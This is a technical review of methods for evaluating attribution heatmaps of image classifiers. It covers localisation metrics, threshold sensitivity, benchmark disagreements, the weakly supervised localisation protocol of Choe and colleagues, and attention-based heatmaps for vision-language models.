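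A score that ignores the size of a heatmap's values can miss changes to the heatmap. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ heatmap to the power 1/8, which strengthens weak values but keeps the pixels in the same order. A pixel-removal score that uses only this order stayed at 0.71, while a combined score that also uses the values fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

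The same change affects two kinds of threshold differently. A pixel at a quarter of the maximum rises to 84% of it, so it now passes the threshold of half the maximum that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use. But the top 10% of pixels are still the same pixels. Karagoz and colleagues keep a fixed share of pixels, so such rescaling doesn't change their thresholded scores. Because the share is fixed, they also keep as many pixels from a heatmap with one sharp peak as from a diffuse one.

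### How the rankings changed

The metrics have different scales, so Karagoz and colleagues converted the scores to z-scores. A z-score is how many standard deviations a method's score is above or below the average of the four methods. The table shows the z-scores for the flat shapes with the top 10% of pixels kept, averaged over the four metrics.

| Method | Mask | Boundary | Box | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
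| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.10 | 0.97 | 0.23 | −0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.78 | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Gradient | −0.90 | −0.71 | −1.01 | −0.40 |

The best-scoring method on the same 140 pictures depends on the form of the reference. Integrated Gradients ranks first when the reference is a mask or a point, Guided Grad-CAM when it is a boundary, and Grad-CAM when it is a box. Only the plain gradient keeps the same rank throughout, in last place.

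On the brain scans, the choice between continuous and thresholded scores matters more. Guided Grad-CAM ranks first against all four forms of reference when the scores are continuous, but Grad-CAM does when only the top 10% of pixels count. This is probably because Guided Grad-CAM puts much of its value on a few pixels, and thresholding counts all the kept pixels equally. On the three-dimensional shapes, thresholding moves Integrated Gradients from first to third when the heatmaps are scored against the mask.

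Karagoz and colleagues focus on a different ranking. For each attribution method, they rank the four forms of reference by average z-score, once with continuous metrics and once with thresholded ones. They compare the two orders with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For Grad-CAM on the flat shapes, four of the six pairs keep their order and two switch, so tau is 4/6 − 2/6 = 0.33. The table gives the average tau over the four methods.

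| Data | Kendall's tau | Methods whose best reference changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | 0.67 | 25% |
| Brain scans | 0.42 | 25% |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 0.42 | 50% |
| Lung scans | −0.17 | 75% |

With only four methods, 25% is one method and 75% is three. The value for the lung scans is negative mainly because the order for Guided Grad-CAM reverses completely.

The lung result is the most striking but also the least certain. Only 50 of the lung scans had outlines, and some of the differences between forms of reference are tiny. The plain gradient's continuous scores, for example, average 1.069 with the mask and 1.064 with the boundary. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the lung scans, one of the forms they had selected was among the top two in only 65% of the samples. They report this check only for continuous scores, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement with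 the thresholded scores is noise.

The z-scores compare each method with the other three on the same form of reference, so a method's "best" reference is the one on which it scores highest relative to those three methods. The method may match a different reference more closely in absolute terms.

Ties can distort this ranking. Karagoz and colleagues observe that thresholding moves Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient towards the point as their best reference, and suggest that thresholding brings out the locations of the two methods' strongest values. But on the flat shapes, the plain gradient's z-scores for the point are −0.81 on IoU and the mass score, and exactly zero on the other two metrics. Integrated Gradients also has zeros on those two, which suggests that all four methods tied. A tie helps a method that usually scores below average, so the point may come out as the gradient's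 best reference simply because half of the metrics gave every method the same score.

### How much the threshold matters

Karagoz and colleagues also varied the share of kept pixels in ten steps from 1% to 100%. They measured how much each score varied across these thresholds using the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values.

| Metric | Sensitivity to the threshold |
|---|---|
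| Pointing game | low |
| IoU, mass score, leakage | moderate |
| Hausdorff distance | high |

The pointing game is stable because the highest pixel is normally the same at any threshold. The distance can jump when one stray pixel in a far corner passes the threshold, because that pixel alone can set the largest distance. The units may also explain part of the difference, since distance has no upper limit while the other scores run from 0 to 1, and the researchers describe no rescaling before they compare the spreads.

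They also found that scores were more stable with the point as the reference than with the mask or the boundary. For IoU, this is largely because the point is so small. The top 1% of a 224 by 224 picture contains about 500 pixels, so the IoU with a 13-pixel disk can't exceed 0.026. For the top 10%, the limit is 0.0026. Scores this close to zero can't vary much, even between good heatmaps and bad ones.

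Their second measure, stability, has a similar problem. It counts a threshold as stable if the score there, and at every higher threshold, is close to the score with 100% of the pixels kept. At 100%, the kept set is the whole image, or at least every nonzero pixel, so the score reflects the size of the region more than the heatmap. On the brain scans, Grad-CAM's IoU with the mask becomes stable only when 90% of the pixels are kept, a threshold nobody would choose to explain a prediction. It would be more useful to check whether the order of the methods stays the same between, say, 5% and 20%.

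### Matching the score to the heatmap

Karagoz and colleagues describe a heatmap's shape without a reference region by keeping its top 10% of pixels and computing two numbers. One is the boundary mass ratio, the share of the kept pixels' total value that lies on the edge of the kept area. If the kept pixels form a solid square 71 pixels wide and all have the same value, 280 of the 5,041 pixels are on the edge, and the ratio is 0.06. If the kept pixels are all isolated from one another, every one is on an edge and the ratio is 1.

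The other number, local entropy, measures how evenly the value is spread within small patches. The researchers divide the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. In a patch whose n kept pixels have the shares π₁ to πₙ of the patch's total value, the entropy is

H = −(Σᵢ πᵢ log πᵢ) / log n

H is 1 if the shares are equal and close to 0 if one pixel has nearly all of the total. Patches with at most one kept pixel get an H of 0, and the local entropy is the average H over all patches.

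Because of the empty patches, this average depends heavily on how many patches contain kept pixels. The solid square touches about 30 of the 196 patches in a 224 by 224 picture, so its local entropy is about 30/196 = 0.15, even though all the values inside it are equal. The same number of equal pixels scattered over the whole picture would give a local entropy close to 1. The measure separates compact heatmaps from scattered ones, but a low value doesn't mean that the values within a patch are uneven.

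Together, the two numbers define four types of heatmap: compact regions, boundaries, broad spreads and scattered specks. Grad-CAM and its relatives consistently produced compact regions. Other methods produced different types depending on the data. Integrated Gradients, for example, produced boundaries on one dataset and scattered specks on another.

Karagoz and colleagues recommend scoring compact heatmaps by their overlap with a mask, and diffuse or boundary-like ones by the pointing game or the mass score. This is reasonable when comparing several classifiers with a single attribution method, because the same metric then applies to every classifier. It also avoids penalising a thin but accurate line along an object's edge for failing to fill the object.

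The advice is risky for comparing attribution methods because it can lead to scoring each method against the reference that suits it best. In the results for the flat shapes, Grad-CAM does best against the box, Guided Grad-CAM against the boundary and Integrated Gradients against the mask, so all three would come first. Matching can also hide a fault. If a heatmap is scattered because the attribution method adds noise, judging it by its peak alone would miss the noise.

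Karagoz and colleagues reduce this risk by also recommending the use of several complementary metrics and reporting threshold stability. But they don't say which metric to rely on when the results conflict.

One alternative is to choose the metric according to the purpose. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, has users describe their problem using a fixed list of properties, including what matters in the application, and recommends metrics to match. It notes that two problems may suit the same type of network but need different metrics. With heatmaps, a doctor who wants to know where to look first needs the peak to be in the right place, while one who wants to see how far a tumour extends needs good overlap with its outline. Every attribution method would then face the same test, which researchers could choose before seeing any heatmaps.

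Without such a commitment, researchers can pick the settings that favour their own method. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) demonstrates this with deletion tests. The researchers varied how many pixels the test removes at a time, what replaces them and whether the heatmaps are normalised, using only values that are common in the literature. On a collection of small chest X-rays, LRP, the plain gradient and KernelSHAP each came first under at least one of the 18 combinations.

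Wickstrøm and colleagues consider localisation scores harder to manipulate because they usually have at most one setting. That may be true of a single formula, but researchers also choose the formula and the reference. With four forms of reference, four distinct metrics and eleven versions of each metric (one continuous and ten thresholded), there are up to 176 ways to score a heatmap. Even the pointing game needs a rule for ties, and in *Playing the Network Backward*, changing that rule removed most of the advantage of KernelSHAP and LIME.

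Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every plausible setting and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder for a method to win because of one favorable setting, but, as they acknowledge, someone still has to decide which settings are plausible. In the example at the start, heatmap A wins three of the five comparisons, but it ties with B if the researcher leaves out boxes as too crude.

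## Attempts at a common protocol

A shared protocol would settle which settings are acceptable before anyone computes a score. It would have to fix at least the following:

- which images to use, and whether each heatmap explains the true class or the class that the model predicted
- which models to explain, how to train them and at which layer to compute the heatmaps
- whether the reference region is an outline, a box or something else
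- how to treat negative values, colour channels and differences in resolution
- which score to compute, with its threshold and its rule for ties
- which images researchers may use to tune a method, and how many settings they may try
- how to average the results, and which baselines to report next to them

The attempts so far fix some of these choices and leave the others to the user.

### Shared code

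*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine several kinds of input, calls the variety of evaluation practices a significant barrier to standard metrics. It describes the software library Quantus as a response. Quantus offers more than 30 scores in six groups: faithfulness, localisation, robustness (whether a heatmap stays stable under small changes), complexity (whether it is concise), randomisation (whether it changes when the model's weights do) and formal axioms. The localisation scores include the pointing game, the mass score and relevance rank accuracy. According to PyPI, the reference region can be a box, an outline or a cell in a grid.

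Shared code ensures that two teams who report the same score have used the same formula. Without it, the same name can refer to different measures. The library InterpretDL has an evaluator called "PointGame", but InterpretDL's *Model Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* lists its output as precision, recall and related measures. By default, the code keeps every pixel above a quarter of the heatmap's maximum. Suppose a heatmap peaks on an object of 40 pixels, and 50 pixels pass this threshold, 20 of them on the object. The pointing game of Zhang and colleagues counts this as a hit because the peak is on the object. InterpretDL's evaluator gives it a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.50.

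Quantus leaves most of the other choices open. Its *User guidelines* warn against just "throwing" metrics at explanations and advise users to read the paper that introduced each metric. They list normalisation and the treatment of negative values among the settings that usually change results significantly. Quantus' *Getting Started* adds that default settings differ between metrics, because some require normalised or unsigned values and others don't. A user who runs two metrics with their defaults may therefore be scoring differently processed versions of the same heatmap. A Quantus tutorial covers how to measure how much a result depends on such settings.

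Software defaults can become an unofficial protocol. Anyone who runs the pointing game in Quantus adopts, knowingly or not, its rule for ties, which favours methods with blocky heatmaps.

### Eight datasets in one format

*Saliency-Bench* also standardises the data, putting eight annotated collections into one format. It scores heatmaps by IoU, the pointing game and insertion, and covers six attribution methods on two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. The table gives the localisation scores of two of the methods on ResNet-18.

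| Task | Reference region | Grad-CAM, IoU | Grad-CAM, hit rate | RISE, IoU | RISE, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | annotators' markings | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Natural or urban scene | annotators' markings | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Lung nodule or none | radiologists' markings | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Pancreatic tumour or none | outline checked by a radiologist | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
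| Prohibited item in a security X-ray | box | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| 37 breeds of pet | outline of the animal | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 127 actions | extracted foreground | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 20 kinds of object | outline of the object | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

RISE did best overall. Across the 16 combinations of dataset and network, it had the highest IoU in ten, the highest hit rate in nine and the highest insertion score in nine. According to the paper's text, Grad-CAM also did better on the two medical datasets, but in the results table it has the lowest IoU of all six methods on both datasets, with both networks.

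The 22% hit rate in the last row of the table is hard to believe. The images come from PASCAL VOC, where Fong and colleagues measured hit rates of 87% to 90% for Grad-CAM. That study used an earlier release, boxes instead of outlines, a 15-pixel margin and other networks, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap. It is also odd for heatmaps with an average IoU of 0.50 to peak outside the object in almost four fifths of the images. The hit rate of a centre point would help to show whether the scoring is faulty, but the results tables don't include this baseline.

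A common file format doesn't make the reference regions equivalent either. A radiologist's outline of a nodule marks the finding itself, while the outline of a dog includes its legs and back, which a classifier may not need to recognise the breed. Averaging over the eight collections would mix these cases.

*Saliency-Bench* also reports an "inter-method reliability analysis", which, despite its name, measures whether the three scores agree with each other for each attribution method. With ResNet-18, the correlation between IoU and the pointing game was 0.85 for Integrated Gradients and 0.09 for the gradient multiplied by the input. For every method except Integrated Gradients, the correlation stayed below 0.45 on both networks. So one score can't stand in for the other, even though both are supposed to measure alignment with the same reference regions.

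The benchmark also scores the attention of the transformer ViT-B/16, which had a higher IoU than all six methods on five of the eight datasets. Both the model and the method differ in this comparison, so it doesn't show that attention explains a given model better.

### Twenty metrics at once

When metrics disagree, researchers can compute many of them and look for trends, as Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) did in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. Their benchmark, LATEC, evaluates 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics for faithfulness, robustness and complexity. It covers photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (objects stored as sets of points in space), with three datasets and three models for each type of data. They published all 326,790 heatmaps and 378,000 scores.

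The metrics often disagreed, even within one group. The table shows how the eleven faithfulness metrics ranked some of the 17 methods on flat images. Gradient SHAP appears in the paper as Expected Gradients, its other name. DeepLIFT SHAP combines DeepLIFT with SHAP, and LRP attention is a method for transformers.

| Method | Mean rank | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 1 | 12 |
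| Gradient SHAP | 5.9 | 1 | 11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 1 | 13 |
| LRP attention | 7.5 | 1 | 17 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 3 | 12 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 1 | 16 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 9 | 17 |

LRP attention ranked first on three of the faithfulness metrics and sixteenth or last on three others, so someone using only one metric could have concluded that it was the best method or the worst.

Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks that different metrics gave a method were closer together than random ranks would be. For faithfulness metrics on images, the ranks were closer than random in every combination of dataset and model for Gradient SHAP, but in none for occlusion. Averaged over all methods, they were closer in 44% of combinations.

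They ranked the methods under each metric rather than trying to decide which metric was right. To produce each ranking, they took each method's median score for every combination of dataset and model, then averaged these medians. They reported the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks to show both the trend and the disagreement. This is more honest than averaging raw scores with different units, but the mean rank still depends on which metrics are included. At least six of the eleven faithfulness metrics remove or restore parts of the input, so a weakness shared by all such tests would heavily affect the mean rank. Adding more metrics of this kind would make the mean rank look more stable without making it more valid.

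The rankings mostly held when Klein and colleagues changed the dataset or the model. The exceptions were LRP and Grad-CAM and its relatives. This is more encouraging than the result from Nishankar and colleagues, whose rankings by hit rate correlated at only 0.35 between models. But the two studies used different metrics, and a ranking has more chances to change across eight models than across three.

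The rankings changed with the type of data. LIME had the worst mean rank for faithfulness on images and the best on point clouds, where the input has fewer dimensions. Klein and colleagues recommend Gradient SHAP as a first choice because it ranked well on faithfulness and robustness. It did so on images, but on point clouds its mean rank for faithfulness was 8.0 out of 14, slightly below the middle.

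LATEC leaves out localisation scores because they require annotated regions. The researchers chose the methods' settings by looking at heatmaps, to avoid tuning them to the metrics. This may introduce a different bias, since people tend to prefer heatmaps that look plausible. In a follow-up test, the rankings of the top five methods were not sensitive to reasonable changes in these settings.

### Sixteen benchmarks and no agreed winner

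In their February 2026 review, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared the conclusions of sixteen image benchmarks that use constructed references and found no consensus on the best attribution method. Such benchmarks ought to agree more, because the experimenter knows which region matters. Most of the sixteen were published without an analysis of earlier ones, so the disagreement had gone largely unnoticed.

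The sixteen benchmarks tested 32 methods in total, with little overlap. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM each appear in eleven benchmarks, while thirteen of the methods appear in only one. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues see some consensus because certain methods never come first, and suggest that these may be unreliable. Never coming first is weak evidence against a method that was tested in only one benchmark.

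Their taxonomy helps explain why the benchmarks are hard to merge. Twelve of the sixteen divide the image into important and unimportant pixels. Yang and Kim's benchmark ranks regions by relative importance, and three others assign values or signs to them. A heatmap that highlights the right object but gets the importance of its parts wrong can score well on the first group and badly on the others.

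Of the sixteen benchmarks in the review, researchers can apply only five to their own data. All five join existing images into one picture, which makes them easy to use, but the known region they test explanations against is always one of those whole images. The benchmarks that offer finer control come with their own fixed images.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues call for a unified framework that integrates the existing benchmarks. Such a framework would make it easier to test the same methods on all of them, which would fill the gaps in coverage. It would not make the same method win on every benchmark, because the benchmarks measure different properties.

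### What happened when a neighbouring field fixed its protocol

Researchers who train classifiers on image labels and then use their heatmaps to locate objects had a similar problem, and some of them tried to fix it. The standard method, the class activation map of 2016, often highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a duck's head. Later methods tried to make networks use more of the object, for example by hiding parts of the training images. Between 2016 and 2019, the best published score rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on a collection of bird photographs and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

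In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues asked how much of this progress was real. The papers rarely tested the same network on the same dataset. They also differed in how they chose the threshold for turning a heatmap into a box. Some kept every pixel above 20% of the maximum, one used 15%, one searched for the best value, and one chose it by "observing a few qualitative results". Several had checked their settings on the test images. All of this requires knowing where the objects are, and these methods are supposed to work without that knowledge.

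The new protocol made that use of annotations explicit and equal. It has three parts:

1. Each dataset has separate images for training, tuning and testing. The training images have only class labels. The tuning images also have boxes or outlines, for example ten images per class on ImageNet. Researchers may use the test images only for the final result.
2. Every method gets 30 random combinations of settings, with the same number of training rounds, and keeps the one that does best on the tuning images.
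3. The score does not depend on a threshold chosen beforehand. For outlines, it is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds. For boxes, it is the share of correctly located objects at whichever threshold works best for that method and dataset.

Choe and colleagues retrained the class activation map and five later methods on three datasets with three networks. They later revised the protocol and repeated the comparison in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. The table gives the average scores in percent and each later method's difference from the class activation map in percentage points.

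| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation map (2016) | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Hide-and-Seek | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| ACoL | −0.9 | −3.7 |
| SPG | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| ADL | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Spot in the centre of the image | 52.3 | 50.5 |
| Network trained on the tuning annotations | 75.7 | 72.3 |

One reason the gains vanished is that many earlier papers counted an image as a success only if the network also classified it correctly. Hide-and-Seek and ACoL did improve classification, by 2.8 and 2.3 points on average in the revised comparison, and the old score made this look like better localisation. Choe and colleagues also cite the choice of threshold, unequal amounts of annotation and different training settings.

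The result in the last row of the table was just as damaging. A simple network trained directly on the small annotated set located objects better than any method that used the set only for tuning. This comparison would not have been fair without a fixed amount of annotation.

The protocol's equal training budget can put a method that needs longer training at a disadvantage. ADL's reported score on the bird photographs with one network was 52.4%, but it reached only 39.2% when retrained, which Choe and colleagues attribute to the shorter training in their common setup. Thirty random trials also explore a method with two settings more thoroughly than one with eight, which favours the class activation map over a method such as SPG. On the other hand, people who use these methods have limited budgets too. The search took about 9,000 GPU hours, which few research groups could repeat for every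 new method.

Choe and colleagues also corrected the protocol soon after publishing it. The first version kept the training checkpoint with the best localisation, but they later concluded that such peaks, which often came early in training, were noise, and switched to the final checkpoint. They also replaced the single IoU cut-off of 0.5 for boxes with an average over 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Hide-and-Seek went from slightly better than the class activation map to slightly worse, but the main conclusion did not change.

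The revised paper applied the same protocol to attribution methods, scoring their heatmaps against outlines in the OpenImages collection. Class activation maps scored 60.5%, Integrated Gradients 57.5%, the plain gradient 54.8% and Guided Backpropagation 54.2%. A spot in the centre scored 46.7%. SmoothGrad did worse than the plain gradient, though its average is given as 44.4% in the paper's table and 49.6% in the text. Choe and colleagues had blurred the gradient-based heatmaps with a filter 127 pixels wide because this raised their scores on the tuning images. The filter is about as wide as the one that raised the grid scores of Integrated Gradients, and it also removes fine detail.

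### Why the precedent fits only part of the problem

When the task is to locate an object, the correct answer is by definition the object's outline. Choe and colleagues prove that thresholding a heatmap may fail to recover this outline even when the heatmap records the evidence perfectly. Suppose a heatmap gives each patch of a photograph the true probability that the image shows a duck, given that patch alone. The duck's head gets 0.9, the water 0.6 and the feet 0.5. Any threshold low enough to keep the feet also keeps the water, so no threshold can produce the duck's outline. A threshold can recover the exact outline only if every part of the object is at least as informative as every part of the background.

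Choe and colleagues treat this as a defect in the task and suggest adding training images of water without ducks, which would make water a weaker cue. That is sensible for finding ducks, but when the aim is to explain a classifier that relies on water, as it relies on tracks to recognise trains, a heatmap that faithfully highlights the water still loses points. Using the same data split, threshold rule and tuning budget for every method makes the scores fair and repeatable, but they still measure how well a heatmap locates the object.

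### Scoring image tokens in vision-language models

Researchers face the same choices, and some new ones, with vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. These models divide the image into cells and represent each cell as a list of numbers called a token. Researchers often use the model's attention to these tokens as a heatmap. But a model has many layers, each with several attention heads that work in parallel, and only some layers attend to the object in the question, so researchers have to choose which ones to use.

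In *Bits, Not Boxes*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to make this choice without annotated boxes. Averaging all the attention works badly because some tokens attract attention whatever the question. In the model Qwen3-VL-8B, the average peaked on the top-left token for 89% of the test questions about COCO photographs. The peak fell on the right object in 9.7% of cases, while a random token would have done so in 19.3%.

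Their method, WhereBits, compares the attention under the question with the attention under a generic request to describe the image. For each head, the score of token n is

d(n) = log₂ P(n | question) − log₂ P(n | generic request)

where P is the token's share of the head's attention to the image. If the question raises a token's share from 1% to 4%, the token scores 2 bits. A corner token that holds 40% under both prompts scores 0, so it no longer dominates the heatmap. WhereBits then gives more weight to the layers in which questions redistribute attention most.

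Fu and colleagues developed the method on 385 calibration questions about COCO images with odd identification numbers and tested it on 393 questions about images with even numbers. They used the labels of the calibration images to set the method's three constants. Because these constants are now fixed, the method needs no boxes when applied to a new model, although its design depended on some.

Scoring tokens instead of pixels requires a rule for when a token counts as part of the object. On COCO, it counts if the object's outline covers at least 25% of the token's cell. In a 448-pixel-wide picture divided into 14 by 14 cells, each cell has 1,024 pixels, so the object must cover 256 of them, which an object of 15 by 15 pixels could never do. For V*, a set of questions about small details, Fu and colleagues therefore count any overlap with the object's box. The table gives hit rates averaged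 over six models, or five for V*. In RefCOCO, the task is to find the object that a phrase describes. ViCrop is an earlier method that also compares two prompts.

| Heatmap | COCO | RefCOCO | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhereBits | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.210 |
| ViCrop, layer chosen with boxes | 0.731 | 0.657 | 0.243 |
| ViCrop, all layers | 0.664 | 0.593 | 0.204 |
| Average attention | 0.221 | 0.184 | 0.002 |
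| Random token | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.013 |

The random baseline makes the table much easier to interpret, because a hit rate of 0.21 would be close to chance on COCO but is sixteen times chance on V*.

Where in the prompt researchers read the attention also matters. Fu and colleagues read it at the point where the model starts its answer. Reading it at the words of the instruction instead raised the hit rate by 0.15 on V* but lowered it by 0.05 on COCO. A common readout makes the comparison between methods uniform, but it doesn't suit every method equally. Switching CARVE, a rival method, from its original readout to the shared one raised its hit rate from 0.454 to 0.505 on COCO but lowered it from 0.518 to 0.462 on RefCOCO.

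The choice of calibration questions also affects the results. When Fu and colleagues calibrated WhereBits on V* instead of COCO, its hit rate on COCO fell from 0.718 to 0.455 for one small model. A protocol would therefore have to specify the calibration data as well as keep them separate from the test data.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether the heatmaps are useful by cropping the image around the highlighted area and showing the model the crop. On V*, this raised accuracy by 6.0 points when they took the model's most probable option letter as its answer. When the model wrote its answer freely, the gain was 2.6 points, and the 95% interval included zero. Many of the free answers contained no option letter, so the score partly measured whether the model followed the answer format.

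Here too, the localisation and faithfulness results differed. On COCO, WhereBits ranked first in a combined deletion and insertion test. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, four other heatmaps ranked ahead of it, including average attention, which had hit the object on COCO only slightly more often than a random token.

### One protocol or several tests

The best argument for a single protocol comes from object localisation, where several years of apparent progress disappeared once every method had the same data, annotations and tuning budget. Attribution research has the same weaknesses, and researchers can choose among many more settings. A fixed protocol would also make it harder for researchers to pick the score that favours their own method, and it would let readers compare papers without repeating the experiments.

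But attribution methods, unlike object localisation, serve more than one aim. Qiu's combined heatmaps for chest X-rays located disease better but were less faithful, and a single ranking would have to count them as either an improvement or a loss. Averaging the localisation and faithfulness scores would hide this conflict.

Researchers also have a reason to optimise for the score if there is only one. For example, changing the temperature setting in *Playing the Network Backward* can easily raise the mass score without changing the model. If everyone reported only that score, new methods would probably produce sharper heatmaps whether or not the models' evidence was concentrated in small areas. Tuning on separate images wouldn't prevent this, because it only stops researchers from fitting the test set.

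The alternative is to define a separate protocol for each use. The following table sketches such protocols, using tests and controls that researchers have already tried or could easily add.

| Use of the heatmap | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a person where an object or lesion is | agreement with annotated outlines or points | centre point; a second annotator |
| Checking that the heatmap depends on the model | same image, two models known to use different features | edge filter |
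| Finding an unwanted cue | images with and without the cue, compared with the change in class score | equally visible decoy cue |
| Cropping an image for a vision-language model | accuracy of the answers with the crop | no crop; random crop |

The first test requires no assumption about which features the model uses. The second and third require separate evidence that the model uses a feature, such as a loss of accuracy when that feature is missing. In the fourth, the heatmap only has to be useful, whether or not it explains the model.

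With several tests available, researchers could run them all and report only the one their method wins, a choice that a protocol is meant to remove. To prevent this, they would have to state the intended use before computing any scores and report every test for that use. The rules of Choe and colleagues apply almost unchanged within each test: separate tuning images, an equal number of trials and a baseline that ignores the model. Choe and colleagues had to correct their own protocol within months, which suggests giving each protocol a version number.
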